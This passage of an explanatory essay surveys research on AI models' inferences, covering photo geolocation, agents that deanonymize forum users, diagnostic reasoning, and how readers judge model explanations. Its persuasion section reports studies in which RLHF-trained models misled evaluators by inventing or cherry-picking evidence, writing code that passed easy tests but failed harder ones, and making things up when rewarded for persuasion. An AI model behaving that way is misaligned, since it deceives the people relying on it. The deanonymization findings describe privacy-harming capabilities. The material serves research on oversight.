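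The researchers also asked the models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed place, as a delivery company might check a driver's photograph. No model was good at telling true claims from false ones. In 84% of the cases where the models accepted a false claim, they stated a confidence of at least 80%.

### Working out who wrote something

Models can make similar leaps from text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a way of turning at a junction, on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. The inference is probably right, but the complaint doesn't rule out another city.

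The study covered 520 Reddit profiles and eight kinds of personal fact, including age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' answer about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched about 95% of the time. The researchers had inferred their answers from the same profiles, but they could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web for the harder cases. They could not confirm most of the facts with the writers, so the model and the researchers could have made the same mistake.

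Later studies used people whose identities were known. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the directly identifying details, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86, so it was right 90% of the time when it named someone.

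Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their real names are easier to find. Accuracy also depends on the share of people who can be found at all, just as a check on proofs works less well when few of the proofs are correct. Suppose the agent searches for 1,000 people, of whom only 100 have left enough traces to be found. If it still finds 67% of those 100 and names the wrong person for 7.4% of all 1,000, it will produce 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones. Its accuracy when it names someone would then fall from 90% to 48%.

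The same agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. It named 11 and declined or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but could check them only by comparing each transcript with the person's published work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on film ratings from the Netflix Prize, a data set that researchers had already shown how to de-anonymise. When given the fewest ratings, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

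### Diagnosis

A diagnosis is also a leap from clues. Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with 750 questions. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new fact. The answer is a rating, from −2 to +2, of how much the fact should change the doctor's view. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung might learn that the patient has just taken a long flight. An answer earns more credit if more members of an expert panel chose it.

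The best model, o3, scored 67.8%. Models often matched medical students but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also chose −2 and +2 too often, treating modest evidence as if it nearly settled the matter. This measures jumping to conclusions more directly than diagnostic accuracy does, since a doctor can jump to a conclusion and still be right.

In another 2025 study, a model did far better than doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult published cases into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or model started with a short summary and had to request each further detail or test before giving a diagnosis. Practising physicians from the United States and Britain, who worked on a subset of the cases, were right 20% of the time on average. On its own, o3 was right 78.6% of the time. A harness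 that gave a model several roles, including one that argued against the leading diagnosis, reached 85.5%.

The physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, which they would normally use for such unusual cases. The cases came from a medical journal that selects them for being instructive, and none of the patients was healthy. The result is strong evidence that models can diagnose difficult cases, but it doesn't show how often they would raise a false alarm in an ordinary clinic. It is also compatible with the findings of McCoy and colleagues, because a model can have learned about far more diseases than a doctor and still overreact to a single new fact.

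Results like these are less certain than grades for proofs. A referee can reject a proof the same day they find that an essential claim is false, but a doctor may have to wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and some patients never return. Experts also disagree more about how far evidence supports a conclusion, which is why answers to the 750 questions can earn partial credit. Researchers tend to test cases whose answers they already know, such as published diagnoses or people who gave their real names, and these may differ from the cases people want a model's help with.

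### What convinces readers

Someone who can't look up the answer to a question has to judge a model's answer from its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) gave people models' answers to factual questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

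Training can make this worse if it rewards a model for convincing people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small models before and after such training. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, which ten students had ten minutes to check.

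Training the model made people approve more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the passage experiment, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. In the programming experiment, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators reported that the trained model had invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages, and that its programs passed their simple tests but failed on harder inputs.

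The evaluators had very little time for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward also encouraged this kind of failure, because a program only had to pass the two easiest tests to earn it. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

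A more serious problem is that the study's code contained major bugs, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% should not be treated as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

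Later work supports the general concern but does not repeat the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test about advising shoppers, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models rewarded only for how much they changed someone's beliefs misbehaved much more, including by making things up. Clearer instructions about strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took honesty into account made the models better behaved and more persuasive. The problem therefore depends partly on the reward, as it does in mathematics when a model earns full credit for a right answer with a bad argument.

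### What helps readers

Steyvers and colleagues also rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, for example by having the model say it was not sure. People then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This can help only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. If a model is sure of a false claim, as models often were when they wrongly confirmed where a photograph came from, wording that matches its confidence would still mislead readers.

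*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction warns readers who notice it, but training a model to write more smoothly could remove the contradiction without correcting the error.

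In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a passage that the human judge could not read. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. The models could quote from the passage, and the system marked which quotations were genuine, so some of the gain probably came from the quotations rather than the argument. One of the two answers was also always right, whereas a reader who asks a model an open question may get only wrong answers.

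A second model can also criticise the first one's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reader to reject good code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.
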